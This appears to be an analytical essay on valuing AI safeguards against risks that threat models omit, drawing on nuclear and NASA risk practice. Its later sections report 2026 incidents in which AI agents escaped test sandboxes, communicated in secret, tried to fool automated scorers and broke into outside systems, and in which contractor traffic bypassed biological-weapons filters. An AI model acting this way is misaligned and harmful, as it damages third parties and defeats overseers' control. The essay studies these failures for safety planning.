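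A related worry is that if small probabilities of enormous harm count, an advocate can demand any precaution by imagining a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that this matters little for AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. That is a reason to take the overall danger seriously, but it doesn't help to choose between safeguards. Ord and colleagues offer a more useful reply, which is that dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, and with no plausible mechanism for either, the two possibilities cancel out. By the same reasoning, a redundant review form should get no credit for guarding against unforeseen failures until somebody can explain how it would help. B passes that test, but this doesn't settle whether B is worth $8 million.

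It is also unclear which measures count as basic. Sorensen and his co-authors found no official definition of defence in depth. People defined it to suit their purpose, and the term grew from a set of physical barriers to an entire safety strategy. Fleming and Silady also note in *A Risk Informed Defense-in-Depth Framework For Existing and Advanced Reactors* that the number of definitions has changed. Without a settled definition, an advocate can call almost any measure a layer of defence.

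Structuralists partly answer this by defining the layers by what they do. A plant needs something to prevent accidents, something to stop them from growing and something to limit the harm. An AI developer could sort its safeguards the same way and require at least one for each job. B would then be basic if no other safeguard did its job, but a second copy of a review form would not be. The layers also have to be independent, as Hansson stresses, so two filters that share a blind spot should not count as two layers. This rule settles which kinds of protection must exist but not how good each has to be, so a developer could satisfy it with a log that nobody reads.

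The complaint that the view protects useless measures has the most evidence. The advisory committee wrote its letter because it had seen "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" block changes that risk analyses supported. These appeals had discouraged new limits on leaks from steam generator tubes, kept quality-assurance rules stricter than necessary and delayed requirements for digital control systems. Sorensen and his co-authors add that the structuralist approach sometimes imposed an excessive burden on the industry, and that regulators responded less vigorously when they learned that a requirement was superfluous than when they learned of an apparent safety problem.

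As a remedy, the committee demanded a justification, as quantitative as possible, that each added layer is both necessary and sufficient. Applying this strictly would bring back the screen, because nobody can quantify the benefit of a layer meant for failures outside the model. If the demand is applied loosely, as with smoke, the decision stays with the same experts whose arbitrary appeals prompted the letter. A measure defended only by the possibility of unforeseen failures is hard to remove, because a year without incidents is not evidence against it. Sorensen and his co-authors tried to limit this problem by reserving this protection for the few main lines of defence and letting risk analysis decide most of the measures beneath them.

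## Screens that allow for what the model omits

A developer can keep using a risk model to screen safeguards but change what happens to those that score badly. People who favour this share the premise, stated by Smith and colleagues for advanced reactors, that a risk assessment based only on identified scenarios is "systematically non-conservative". People who rely on such an assessment tend to accept more risk than they realise.

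Several rules would allow for what the model omits, and they treat the same measure quite differently. We can compare them on the three invented measures from earlier. Classifier A costs $10 million a year and averts $30 million of a $100 million modelled loss. B, logging and incident response, costs $8 million and averts $4 million of the modelled loss plus a fifth of any omitted loss. D, the redundant form, costs $5 million and averts 1% of all losses. A good rule would keep A, keep B if the omitted loss is above $20 million, and drop D unless the omitted loss is above $400 million.

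### Multiplying the modelled risk

The simplest correction is to assume that the true risk is some multiple of the modelled risk and to scale up every measure's benefit by that multiple, as reactor owners do to allow for fires and earthquakes. If the developer doubles the benefits, they become $60 million for A, $8 million for B and $2 million for D. B now just covers its cost and passes the screen, while D still fails.

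These verdicts look right, but the figures behind two of them are wrong. If the omitted loss is $100 million, so that the true risk is double the modelled risk, A averts $30 million, B $24 million and D $2 million. Doubling overstates A's benefit by a factor of two and understates B's by a factor of three. It is accurate only for D, because D cuts omitted losses by the same fraction as modelled ones. Doubling also leaves any measure that scores zero, like the filtered vent, at zero.

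A multiplier also leaves the ranking of the measures unchanged, so it makes no difference to a developer who spends a fixed budget from the top of the list down. The second classifier from the earlier budget example, E, costs as much as B and averts $24 million of modelled harm. If the omitted loss were $200 million, B would avert $44 million and E still only $24 million. Tripling the modelled benefits would still rank E above B, with $72 million against $12 million.

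NASA's approach to the same problem is better supported by evidence. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (2016), Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett studied how much risk assessments of new systems underestimate risk. Unknown risks are those nobody has identified. Underappreciated risks are known but rated too low, as they were in both shuttle disasters. Before Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers knew that its rubber seals could fail in the cold. Before Columbia was lost in 2003, they knew that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. Earlier successes had made them overconfident.

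To estimate the gap, they started from a shuttle risk model built after the loss of Columbia. They then replaced the probabilities of those two types of accident with the lower ones analysts might have used if neither accident had happened. Just before Challenger's last flight, the full risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown. From this and the failure records of other rockets, they drew up guidelines for the margin ratio, which is the unknown and underappreciated risk divided by the known risk. The table below simplifies the guidelines, and its last two columns apply them to B and D by multiplying each modelled benefit by the ratio plus one.

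| Margin ratio | Conditions | Main evidence | B's scaled benefit (cost $8m) | D's scaled benefit (cost $5m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with risk now level | Four launch systems after 125 flights | $4m | $1m |
| About 1 | Mild time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, familiar technology | Delta rocket, first 75 flights | $8m | $2m |
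| About 2 | Moderate time pressure, new technology, cost and schedule at least level with safety | Atlas rocket, first 75 flights | $12m | $3m |
| About 4 | Significant time pressure, new technology, cost or schedule at least level with safety | Space shuttle, first 75 flights | $20m | $5m |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, technology well beyond existing knowledge, cost or schedule well ahead of safety | Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, first 75 flights | Up to $40m | Up to $10m |

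Benjamin and colleagues consider a ratio of 4 typical for complex systems with little or no operating experience. At that ratio, the redundant form breaks even. This would be correct if the form prevented 1% of a $400 million loss that the model omits. But nobody can measure an effect that small, so a large multiplier lets a safeguard pass based on a guess about a tiny effect.

NASA's analysts use the ratio to tighten the limit on modelled risk, not to score individual measures. If NASA would tolerate at most a 1 in 100 chance of losing a crew, a ratio of 4 would require the modelled chance to be no higher than 1 in 500. Designers must then make the system safer, but they can show compliance only by reducing modelled risk. In the example, that gives them a strong reason to buy A and little reason to buy B.

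Benjamin and colleagues partly recognise this problem. They argue that a measure against a known risk also reduces unknown and underappreciated risk, but only if the measure is generic. After the Columbia accident, NASA photographed the shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage. The photographs could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. A fix aimed at only one scenario would not have had this benefit. A developer could therefore apply the multiplier only to generic measures. With an omitted loss of $100 million, A would then correctly score $30 million, but B would still score $8 million instead of $24 million.

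The ratios themselves do not transfer easily to AI. They assume a full-scope risk assessment whose results are consistent with those for similar systems with long operating records. Benjamin and colleagues warn against applying them when analysts knowingly leave out important sources of risk, as they often do in AI threat models.

A multiplier takes almost no effort to apply, but it can lead a developer to overspend on narrow filters. It is also easy to manipulate. Someone who wants to drop B can propose a multiplier of 1.9, which gives B a benefit of $7.6 million. Choosing the multiplier before scoring any measure would prevent this. NASA's conditions also help because they tie the number to facts about the project, but a manager has to admit that the schedule matters as much as safety to get a ratio of 4 instead of 1.

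### Asking how much missing risk a measure needs

A developer can publish each measure's break-even omitted risk and ask reviewers whether the model might have missed that much, rather than guess the omitted loss. B breaks even if the model omitted $20 million of risk, and D if it omitted $400 million. A is worth its cost on modelled risk alone. Smith and colleagues suggest judging the size of unknown risk from its past size in similar activities, allowing for complexity, novelty and schedule pressure. They imagine an organisation that puts it at about half of all risk. In the example, that would be $100 million, which is well above the break-even figure for B and far below the one for D.

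The gap between B and D depends on assuming that B prevents 20% of omitted losses and D only 1%. If D's advocate claimed 20%, D's break-even would also be $20 million. Reviewers should therefore ask how a safeguard would prevent omitted losses before they accept a percentage for it.

Smith and colleagues list measures that can help against risks nobody has described: tests designed to expose hidden weaknesses, monitoring for early signs of trouble, generous margins, and controls that cover large classes of scenario. Logging counts as monitoring, and an incident response team covers a large class of scenarios, but a second copy of a form fits none of these categories. If reviewers conclude that D prevents nothing outside the model, the risk that the model omits cannot justify D, however large that risk is.

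This rule takes up reviewers' time, and they may still reasonably disagree over whether a model has missed $20 million of risk.

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND for long-term policy problems, is a way to choose without settling such disputes. Analysts test each option against many possible futures, find the conditions in which it does badly, and then look for an option that performs tolerably across most of the futures. They often compare options by regret, the gap between an option's result in a given future and the best result available in that future.

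Suppose the developer in the example cannot rule out any omitted loss between zero and $100 million. Its maximum regret from buying B is $4 million, which occurs if the omitted loss is zero. Its maximum regret from not buying B is $16 million, which occurs if the omitted loss is $100 million. If it wants to limit its worst regret, it should buy B. It should also buy A, which makes a net $20 million throughout that range, but not D, which loses money throughout it.

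Whether the developer keeps B depends on the maximum assumed for the omitted loss. If that maximum were $40 million, the worst regret would be $4 million whether the developer kept or dropped B, and with any lower maximum the developer would drop it. An analyst who wants a particular answer can therefore get it by adjusting the range. Running thousands of futures doesn't account for omitted threats if the analyst builds all of them from the listed scenarios.

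### Reversing the burden of proof

An ordinary screen drops a measure unless its advocates can show that it is worth its cost. British safety regulation puts the burden on those who would leave the measure out, by requiring organisations to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An organisation can usually stop adding measures only when their cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to their benefit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) traces the framework to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 and reports that industries around the world have since adopted it.

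Critics complain that "grossly disproportionate" is vague. If "grossly" means more than three times, the developer keeps A, which costs a third of its modelled benefit, and B, which costs twice its modelled benefit, but drops D, which costs five times its modelled benefit. But a factor of three gives the same results as tripling every modelled benefit, so both methods reject any safeguard that costs something but has a modelled benefit of zero.

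The reversed burden adds something only if it also covers benefits outside the model. To drop a measure, the developer would then have to show that it does little against unforeseen failures. That is easy for D, because the first form already collects the same information, but it would be hard for B.

An incomplete model can also prevent the ALARP test from being applied where it should be. In the British nuclear industry, according to Koessler and colleagues, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The ALARP test usually applies between two such thresholds. A plant with a modelled risk of one in two million would fall below the lower threshold, so the test would not be applied. But if the omitted risk were four times the modelled risk, the plant's true risk would be one in 400,000, and the test should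 apply.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, recommend ALARP for advanced AI. They start from the problem that a standard risk assessment seems to assign infinite severity to a system with even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, which makes it hard to see how anyone could deploy it. They think ALARP eases this problem because whoever is responsible for the risk can go ahead once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. However, if the harm counts as infinite, no finite cost can be disproportionate to reducing it, so the developer would still have to put a finite value on the catastrophe before applying the test.

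With a factor of three, a developer may spend up to $3 for each dollar of modelled harm it averts. That is tolerable for one important safeguard, but the rule also admits cheap measures that do very little. Ten forms that cost $2.5 million each and avert $1 million each would all pass, costing $25 million in total to avert $10 million of modelled harm. Koessler and colleagues note complaints that ALARP leads to harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation.

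A developer can also escape the test by exaggerating costs. Raising the estimate for B from $8 million to $13 million would be enough to drop B. In the arrangement Feakins and colleagues describe, the risk owner decides whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more to reduce it, so an outsider needs to check the estimates.

### Protecting some layers from the screen

American reactor owners who want to change a requirement in their licence can use a risk model to support the request, but a favourable result is not enough. Under the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, the change should satisfy five principles:

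- It complies with current regulations, unless the owner is explicitly asking for an exemption.
- It is consistent with defence in depth.
- It leaves sufficient safety margins.
- Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the NRC's safety goals.
- The owner monitors its effects.

The guide also describes a more lenient policy. Plants would still have had to provide adequate protection, the level of safety that the law requires regardless of cost, but they could have removed any measure beyond that if it did not substantially reduce risk or if its continuing cost exceeded its safety benefit. This policy closely resembles the screen in the example. The NRC rejected it because of uncertainties and because new safety issues kept emerging even though the industry was mature.

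An AI developer could apply the same principles to its own safeguards. Removing D would raise modelled risk by about 1%, and the original form would still work, so the developer could remove it. Removing B would raise modelled risk by about 4%, which might also count as small. But if no other safeguard detects and contains trouble after prevention fails, removing B would breach the defence-in-depth principle. The developer could remove A only if something else blocked most of the same misuse, because otherwise the increase in risk would not be small.

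The NRC judges the effect on defence in depth by looking at four layers: a robust design, the prevention of severe accidents, the containment of radioactive material, and the protection of the public through siting, shelter and evacuation. It wants a reasonable balance among them, though owners may change how they achieve it. It also prefers engineered features to programmes such as training and inspection, and warns against relying too heavily on such programmes. B depends on a team of people, so a developer that followed the NRC would not accept B as a reason to remove technical barriers.

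The guide endorses NUREG-1855, the advice of Drouin and colleagues on handling uncertainty. Its bounding analysis can show whether a known omission matters to a decision. For example, if the developer's model leaves out misuse by contractors, and a pessimistic estimate of the loss is $15 million a year, B would avert $3 million of it. B's total benefit would rise to $7 million, still less than its cost, so this omission alone would not justify B.

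The NRC's *Severe Accident Risk Analysis* includes a study of adding filtered vents to certain boiling-water reactors. Analysts compared costs and benefits at $2,000 per person-rem and again at $4,000, then rated each option on qualitative factors. The higher price scales up benefits the model already counts, whereas the qualitative ratings allow some credit for a benefit it leaves out.

Exempting B from the screen wastes $4 million a year if the model omits nothing. A developer might also try to get round the exemption by weakening a layer in small steps. Ten changes that each raise modelled risk by 1% would together raise it by about 10%, which is why the NRC expects owners to track the cumulative effect. A safeguard's advocates can game the rule too, by persuading the developer to count it as a layer. The rule keeps a useless measure if it is the only one in its layer, at least until the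 developer finds a better one.

A bigger obstacle is that the guide protects what a plant already has. An American reactor starts from a detailed set of licence requirements. An AI developer that has never kept logs or had a response team has nothing for the guide to protect, so somebody must first write down which layers it needs.

### Hiding a scenario and rerunning the screen

Statisticians often test a forecasting method by hiding some of the data and checking whether the method can predict it. A developer could test its screen in a similar way by deleting a known scenario from the risk model, rerunning the screen, and checking whether it now drops any safeguard that would have been worth adopting. This is a proposal, but Benjamin and colleagues did something similar in their shuttle study. They altered the probabilities of two known scenarios to see how much risk an earlier assessment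 would have missed, though they did not test which safeguards this would have affected.

In the example, the developer might first delete from the model the misuse that A blocks, which accounts for $40 million of the loss. A's benefit falls to zero, so A fails the screen. The developer knows that this misuse is real, so it learns that overlooking one threat would have cost it a net $20 million a year. B scores $2.4 million and D scores $0.6 million on the remaining $60 million of risk, and both fail. They also fail when the model includes the misuse, so the test reveals no mistake about either.

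This version of the test is unfair to B, which does little against known threats because the developer mostly guards against them by other means. No such defences would exist for a threat that nobody foresaw. When the developer removes a scenario, it should therefore also remove the defences designed for it.

Suppose cyber-attacks account for $30 million of the modelled loss. Without the safeguards designed against them, they would cause $100 million, of which B would prevent 20%. If the developer overlooks cyber-attacks, the model contains $70 million of risk, and B fails the screen with a score of $2.8 million. Dropping B is a costly mistake, because it would actually avert $22.8 million, including $20 million from the overlooked attacks. D would avert $1.7 million in total, so dropping it is still correct. A keeps its $30 million benefit and passes.

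The exercise also gives some evidence about the 20% figure, which has so far been a guess. The developer can study how well B would have coped with familiar threats if it had not prepared for them. This may overstate how well B would handle unforeseen threats, because threats that people foresaw may also be easier to notice once they begin.

The test requires a rerun for each scenario. It also requires an estimate of the damage each scenario would do without its dedicated defences, which may be hard to obtain. Analysts can also make a screen look more reliable than it is by dividing the scenarios finely. If they split cyber-attacks into nine similar entries and delete one at a time, the other eight will still support much the same safeguards. Deleting whole families of related scenarios avoids this. A useless measure gains little however the scenarios are divided, because it averts very little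 damage in any family.

### Shelving a measure instead of rejecting it

A developer that finds the case for B too weak can shelve it and write down what would reopen the decision, such as an incident with a cause outside the threat model, an outside reviewer finding a missing pathway, B's cost falling to $4 million, or a fixed review date. The developer would simply adopt A. It could shelve D as well, but D's cost would have to fall from $5 million to $1 million before the modelled benefit covered it. Keeping many such measures under review would waste attention, so rejecting D outright makes more sense.

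Without a rule of this kind, a safeguard rejected early can stay rejected after the model that justified the decision is no longer in use, as can happen to reactor measures dropped in a first screen. Feakins and colleagues describe hazard logs, in which safety engineers record the hazards they still have to deal with, and tracking systems that assign the necessary actions. A log of shelved safeguards could work the same way, with a named person responsible for each entry.

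Waiting for evidence works best if failures are frequent and survivable. Benjamin and colleagues found that the chance of losing a launch vehicle typically halved over about 40 flights, because engineers fixed hidden problems as flights exposed them, losing some vehicles in the process. If the omitted loss is $100 million, a developer that shelves B gives up a net $16 million for every year it waits. If the event that leads the developer to reopen the decision is itself a catastrophe, the new decision comes too late to prevent it.

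B is also a poor candidate for shelving because its logs are one of the main ways the developer would notice an incident with an unexpected cause. Without them, the developer may miss the event that should make it reconsider shelving B. Shelving a measure is safer when the problem it addresses would be obvious anyway.

A developer that does not intend to reconsider can also choose trigger events that will never occur, or reserve the right to decide whether an incident was "serious" enough to count. Precise wording and a fixed review date make both harder.

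### Letting estimates inform AI decisions

Koessler and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, make the most direct case for a middle course in AI. They advise companies to set risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be, and to use them to help choose the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. They recommend that companies then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions such as whether to release a system. Risk estimates should inform these decisions but not determine them until the estimates become more reliable.

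Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for caution about risk estimates. There are few past incidents to learn from, and researchers do not understand well why AI systems fail. Companies know what their systems can do, but governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. Risk estimates are also unreliable for rare disasters and for threats that nobody has thought of. Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to consider expert judgement and principles of safe design as well, including redundancy and defence in depth.

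Their advice is mostly about decisions to release AI systems, but it can be adapted to the choice of safeguards. They suggest that crossing a risk threshold could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests. Similarly, a low score in a screen could lead to a second review instead of rejection. A would pass at once, while B and D would go to review. A reviewer who asked how each might help in an unforeseen failure would find an answer only for B. The process would take longer, since someone would have to review every measure with a low score.

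The weakness of this approach is the discretion it gives the company. Koessler and colleagues would allow a company to keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is unsafe, if the system's benefits are substantial or there are good reasons to doubt the estimates. The same company could trust its estimates when they show that an expensive safeguard has little benefit. Requiring the company to state in advance how much weight it will give the estimates would limit this selective trust.

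Companies might also produce low estimates on purpose to stay under a threshold. Koessler and colleagues suggest countering this with regulatory checks, outside assessors, and a separate assessor for each step of an attack. Separate assessors make it harder for anyone to manipulate the total estimate, but an assessor who looks at only one step is not well placed to notice that a whole pathway is missing.

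They expected companies to rely more on risk estimates as the estimates improved. More estimates have become available since 2024, including the nine cyber-attack models, though Murray and colleagues do not think those are ready to be used directly in decisions. A developer could also base a screen on a separate term for unlisted pathways, like the one in Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, but would still need to estimate how much each safeguard reduces that term.

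## How much risk lies outside the models

Whether measure B, logging with an incident response team, is worth buying depends largely on how much risk the model misses. In the invented example, B pays for itself if at least a sixth of all risk lies outside the model, while D, the redundant form, requires at least four fifths. Nobody can measure that share in advance, but past predictions can be compared with what happened later. Reactors and the Space Shuttle ran for decades after analysts had estimated how often they would fail, and in 2026 two AI developers had serious security failures not long after publishing accounts of what might go wrong.

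These comparisons mix omitted risk with what Benjamin and colleagues call underappreciated risk, which comes from failures that people knew about but rated too low.

### Three Mile Island as a test of WASH-1400

American regulators once argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident. In 1966 experts realised that a molten core in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that such accidents were very unlikely, so they needed to estimate the probability. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, usually known as WASH-1400 and led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, modelled one plant of each main American type. It put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

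The team left out sabotage and applied the results from two plants to about a hundred. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported that it could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but that the study greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) announced that it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable.

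The Three Mile Island accident began when the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened as it should have but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators misread their instruments, believed the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted.

The accident vindicated the study in one respect. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, minor equipment failures and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden rupture of a very large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded from the study's figures that the industry should have expected a similar accident within the roughly 400 reactor-years that American plants had run.

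The estimate for core melts matched experience less well. At one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a melt in 400 reactor-years was only 2%. The analysts had allowed for operators who forget a step or carry it out wrongly, but they had no good way to model operators who misunderstand the situation and deliberately turn down a working safety system. This kind of error was foreseeable. In 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also cut back the emergency cooling when a relief valve stuck open. That reactor was running at low power and came to no harm, and the lesson did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

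One accident is too little data to tell whether the true rate was one in 20,000 or one in 400 per reactor-year, but near misses provide more. In a study for the NRC, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) reviewed incident reports from 1969 to 1979, estimated how close each event had come to severe core damage, and added up the results. Their estimate was between one in 590 and one in 220 per reactor-year, roughly 30 to 90 times the WASH-1400 figure. The industry's safety institute replied that this was far too high. Much of the total came from Three Mile Island, so the estimate was less independent of that accident than it appears.

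American plants have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core melt. If the rate were still one per 400 reactor-years, the chance of such a record would be less than one in 10,000. Either the near-miss estimate was too high or plants became much safer after 1979, and probably both.

### Which core melts to count

Worldwide comparisons include more accidents, but people disagree about which ones to count. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014), in *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, counted eleven core melts, including several in early experimental and gas-cooled reactors. Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence (2012), in a study of radioactive fallout, counted only accidents at the top of the international severity scale, which gave them four reactors, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, in 14,500 reactor-years. They rounded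 the rate down to one in 5,000 reactor-years and still found it about 200 times a 1990 NRC estimate for meltdowns that escape containment.

The table below compares the WASH-1400 figure with the number of core melts under several ways of counting them. At one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, we would expect about 0.7 in 14,500 reactor-years. The last column gives the chance of seeing at least the number counted if that rate were correct and accidents were independent.

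| Accidents counted, to 2011 | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance if the true rate were one in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven in the longest list | 11 | One in 1,300 | Below one in a billion |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, three reactors at Fukushima | 5 | One in 2,900 | About one in 1,000 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | One in 4,800 | 4% |
| Three Mile Island and Fukushima, without Chernobyl | 2 | One in 7,300 | 16% |

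The model fits the record very poorly in the first row and reasonably well in the last. Judging it on the worldwide record is somewhat unfair, since Rasmussen's team modelled two American plants. The American record alone has one core melt at a large commercial plant in more than 4,400 reactor-years. If the model's figure is right, the chance of at least one melt in that time is about one in five, so the American record is no reason to reject the figure.

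John Downer, a sociologist who studies technological risk, thinks this sort of trimming is a habit. His *Disowning Fukushima* (2014) describes four arguments nuclear experts use to protect the credibility of their assessments after an accident, each of which takes the accident out of the count. They argue that the assessment did not really fail, that the plant was unlike other plants, that its owners broke the rules, or that engineers have since fixed the problem.

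Some of the exclusions are fair. Chernobyl's reactor had a dangerous design that no American plant shares, so its failure is weak evidence about them. Later repairs are also a reason to expect fewer accidents, although they mean that the accident record comes from plants that have since changed. Excluding an accident because the owners broke the rules is much harder to defend, because other owners will break rules too, and a model that leaves this out omits one of the ways plants fail.

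The nuclear record suggests that early models understated the risk by a factor of about one to fifteen, depending on the count. The record doesn't show how much of that gap came from missing scenarios. At Fukushima much of it probably did, because a single tsunami disabled several reactors, and analysts often modelled reactors one at a time.

### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle's record is easier to interpret because nobody disputes the number of losses. NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions between 1981 and 2011 and lost two, or about one in 68. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the first loss, reported that NASA's managers had put the risk at about one in 100,000 per flight and its working engineers at about one in 100. The chance of losing two or more of 135 flights would have been about one in a million at the managers' figure and 39% at the engineers'.

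As the programme ended, NASA analysts led by Teri Hamlin applied their latest risk model to the Shuttle as it was at earlier dates. They put the risk at roughly one in ten for the earliest flights and about one in 90 for the last. The one-in-ten estimate was made with hindsight and may be somewhat high. Challenger broke up on the 25th flight, and if the risk had been one in ten throughout, NASA would have had a small but not negligible chance, 8%, of completing the first 24 safely.

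Benjamin and colleagues found a fivefold gap between modelled and total risk for the period just before Challenger's last flight. If the gap had consisted entirely of omitted risk, four fifths of the total would have lain outside the model, the share at which even D breaks even. But most of it was underappreciated risk, since engineers already knew about the seals and the foam.

The distinction may matter less than it seems for a measure like B. Suppose the AI developer's list of threats were complete, but the losses from those threats were really $500 million a year instead of $100 million. B would avert 4% of that, or $20 million, and pass the screen without any credit for omitted risk. The distinction still matters for a measure that scores zero, like the filtered vent.

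### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents (AI systems that act on a computer over many steps) inside closed environments meant to keep them off the internet. Some got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

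Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer.

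OpenAI had foreseen some of this. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 listed the undermining of safeguards as a subject for further research, but set no threshold for it. In its technical report on the break-in, OpenAI states that the controls on its test environment were meant to address uncontrolled network activity and visits to prohibited destinations, so it had recognised the danger of an agent reaching the internet. It had not expected agents to cooperate. According to OpenAI, the combination of this cooperation, unknown software flaws and indirect network routes defeated its controls.

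A risk model can greatly underestimate risk if it ignores cooperation between agents. As an invented example, suppose an agent must get past three barriers and has a one in 100 chance at each. An agent working alone has a one in a million chance of passing all three, so the chance that at least one of 1,200 such agents succeeds is about 0.12%. If each agent that gets past a barrier tells the others how, all 1,200 can work on each barrier in turn, and some agent is almost certain to pass all three. A model that treated the agents as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 800, even if it included every scenario and the right probability for each barrier.

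By July, some OpenAI employees had already seen the cooperation that the threat model omitted. According to OpenAI, agents began leaving notes for one another in May, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet and an internal team had noticed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken control of a shared internal service, and they took it offline. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents found a new way to communicate the next day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not recognise the significance of the messages at the time. A developer that updated its threat model only every few months would have had no chance to include this cooperation.

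After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, or about one in 23,500, a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected, and the earliest case dated from April. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left a connection open.

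The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. One recognised that they were real and continued. Another suspected this but later dismissed the idea. Software it published ran on 15 outside systems. A third stopped. Anthropic cautions against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled cases, and regards all of them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values.

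These breaches do not fit well into the threat models Anthropic had published. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) is about catastrophic harm, and most of the report's eight pathways concern a model that sabotages research, hides flaws in code or escapes its developer's control. By Anthropic's account, none of the models in the July review set out to escape. The February threat model allowed for "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations. The version published in April, the month of the first breach, excluded honest mistakes, and the same document listed the isolation of test environments among Anthropic's protections.

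Anthropic has a partial defence, because in February it claimed only that its eight pathways, together with others that similar safeguards would address, covered the vast majority of the relevant risk. Similar safeguards might have stopped the breaches, since Anthropic says that checking the network connections and monitoring the tests in real time would have helped. But nobody had applied them, because tests that contained only fictional targets looked harmless. Anthropic now writes that "we need to change how we model such threats".

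In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August edition, the blogger thezvi (2026) finds it odd that cyber risks are still not among the report's core threat models. They are usually left out because a cyber-attack is seldom catastrophic by itself. That reason may be sound for a report on catastrophe, but a developer that used the same list to screen all its safeguards would assign no value to one that only stopped its models from breaking into other companies' systems. Anthropic did raise its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

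### A filter that did not cover everyone

The gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters was a different kind of failure. The risk assessment included both the harm and the safeguard, but omitted a whole group of people to whom the safeguard did not apply.

According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people working through outside vendors exchanged about 133 million messages with Anthropic's models between May 2025 and April 2026, and the filters did not run on any of that traffic. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both blocking and record-keeping. Many of the vendors lacked screening that could have kept out even the less capable kind of attacker Anthropic worries about.

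In February, nine months after the gap opened, Anthropic listed the ways an attacker might get persistent help with a biological weapon. These included jailbreaks (methods of getting round a model's safeguards), stolen model weights and the abuse of exemptions granted to trusted customers. One of the eight entries is redacted, so outsiders cannot tell from the list alone whether it concerned contractors, but Anthropic has since acknowledged that the February assessment did not consider these platforms at all.

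The February document also shows what sort of failure Anthropic did expect. It had exempted up to 10,000 users at a life-sciences company, a few hundred others, and government staff with security clearances. Excluding the government staff, there were nearly five times as many contractors as known exempt users. Anthropic had also considered temporary filter outages, which it expected to be rare. It regularly tested whether the filters blocked the same prompts on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service, but these tests could not detect an inconsistency on a platform that was missing from the test list.

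In the earlier example, Classifier A averted a modelled $30 million a year. If a fifth of the attackers could use a route that A did not cover, A would avert $24 million. If all the attackers moved to that route, A would avert nothing.

The gap seems to have done little damage. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had a model search every message that people sent during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, which is reassuring if the model flagged the right transcripts. Anthropic still concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That seems right, since there had already been another issue at the same vendors, where a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work,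 including an advanced model without its biological filters.

### Omissions that nobody notices

Counting incidents like these would underestimate the omitted risk, because people learn of an omission when it causes trouble or when somebody searches for it. Anthropic found its three breaches only because OpenAI's accident prompted it to look, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Other developers may have similar gaps that they have not found because they have not searched their records.

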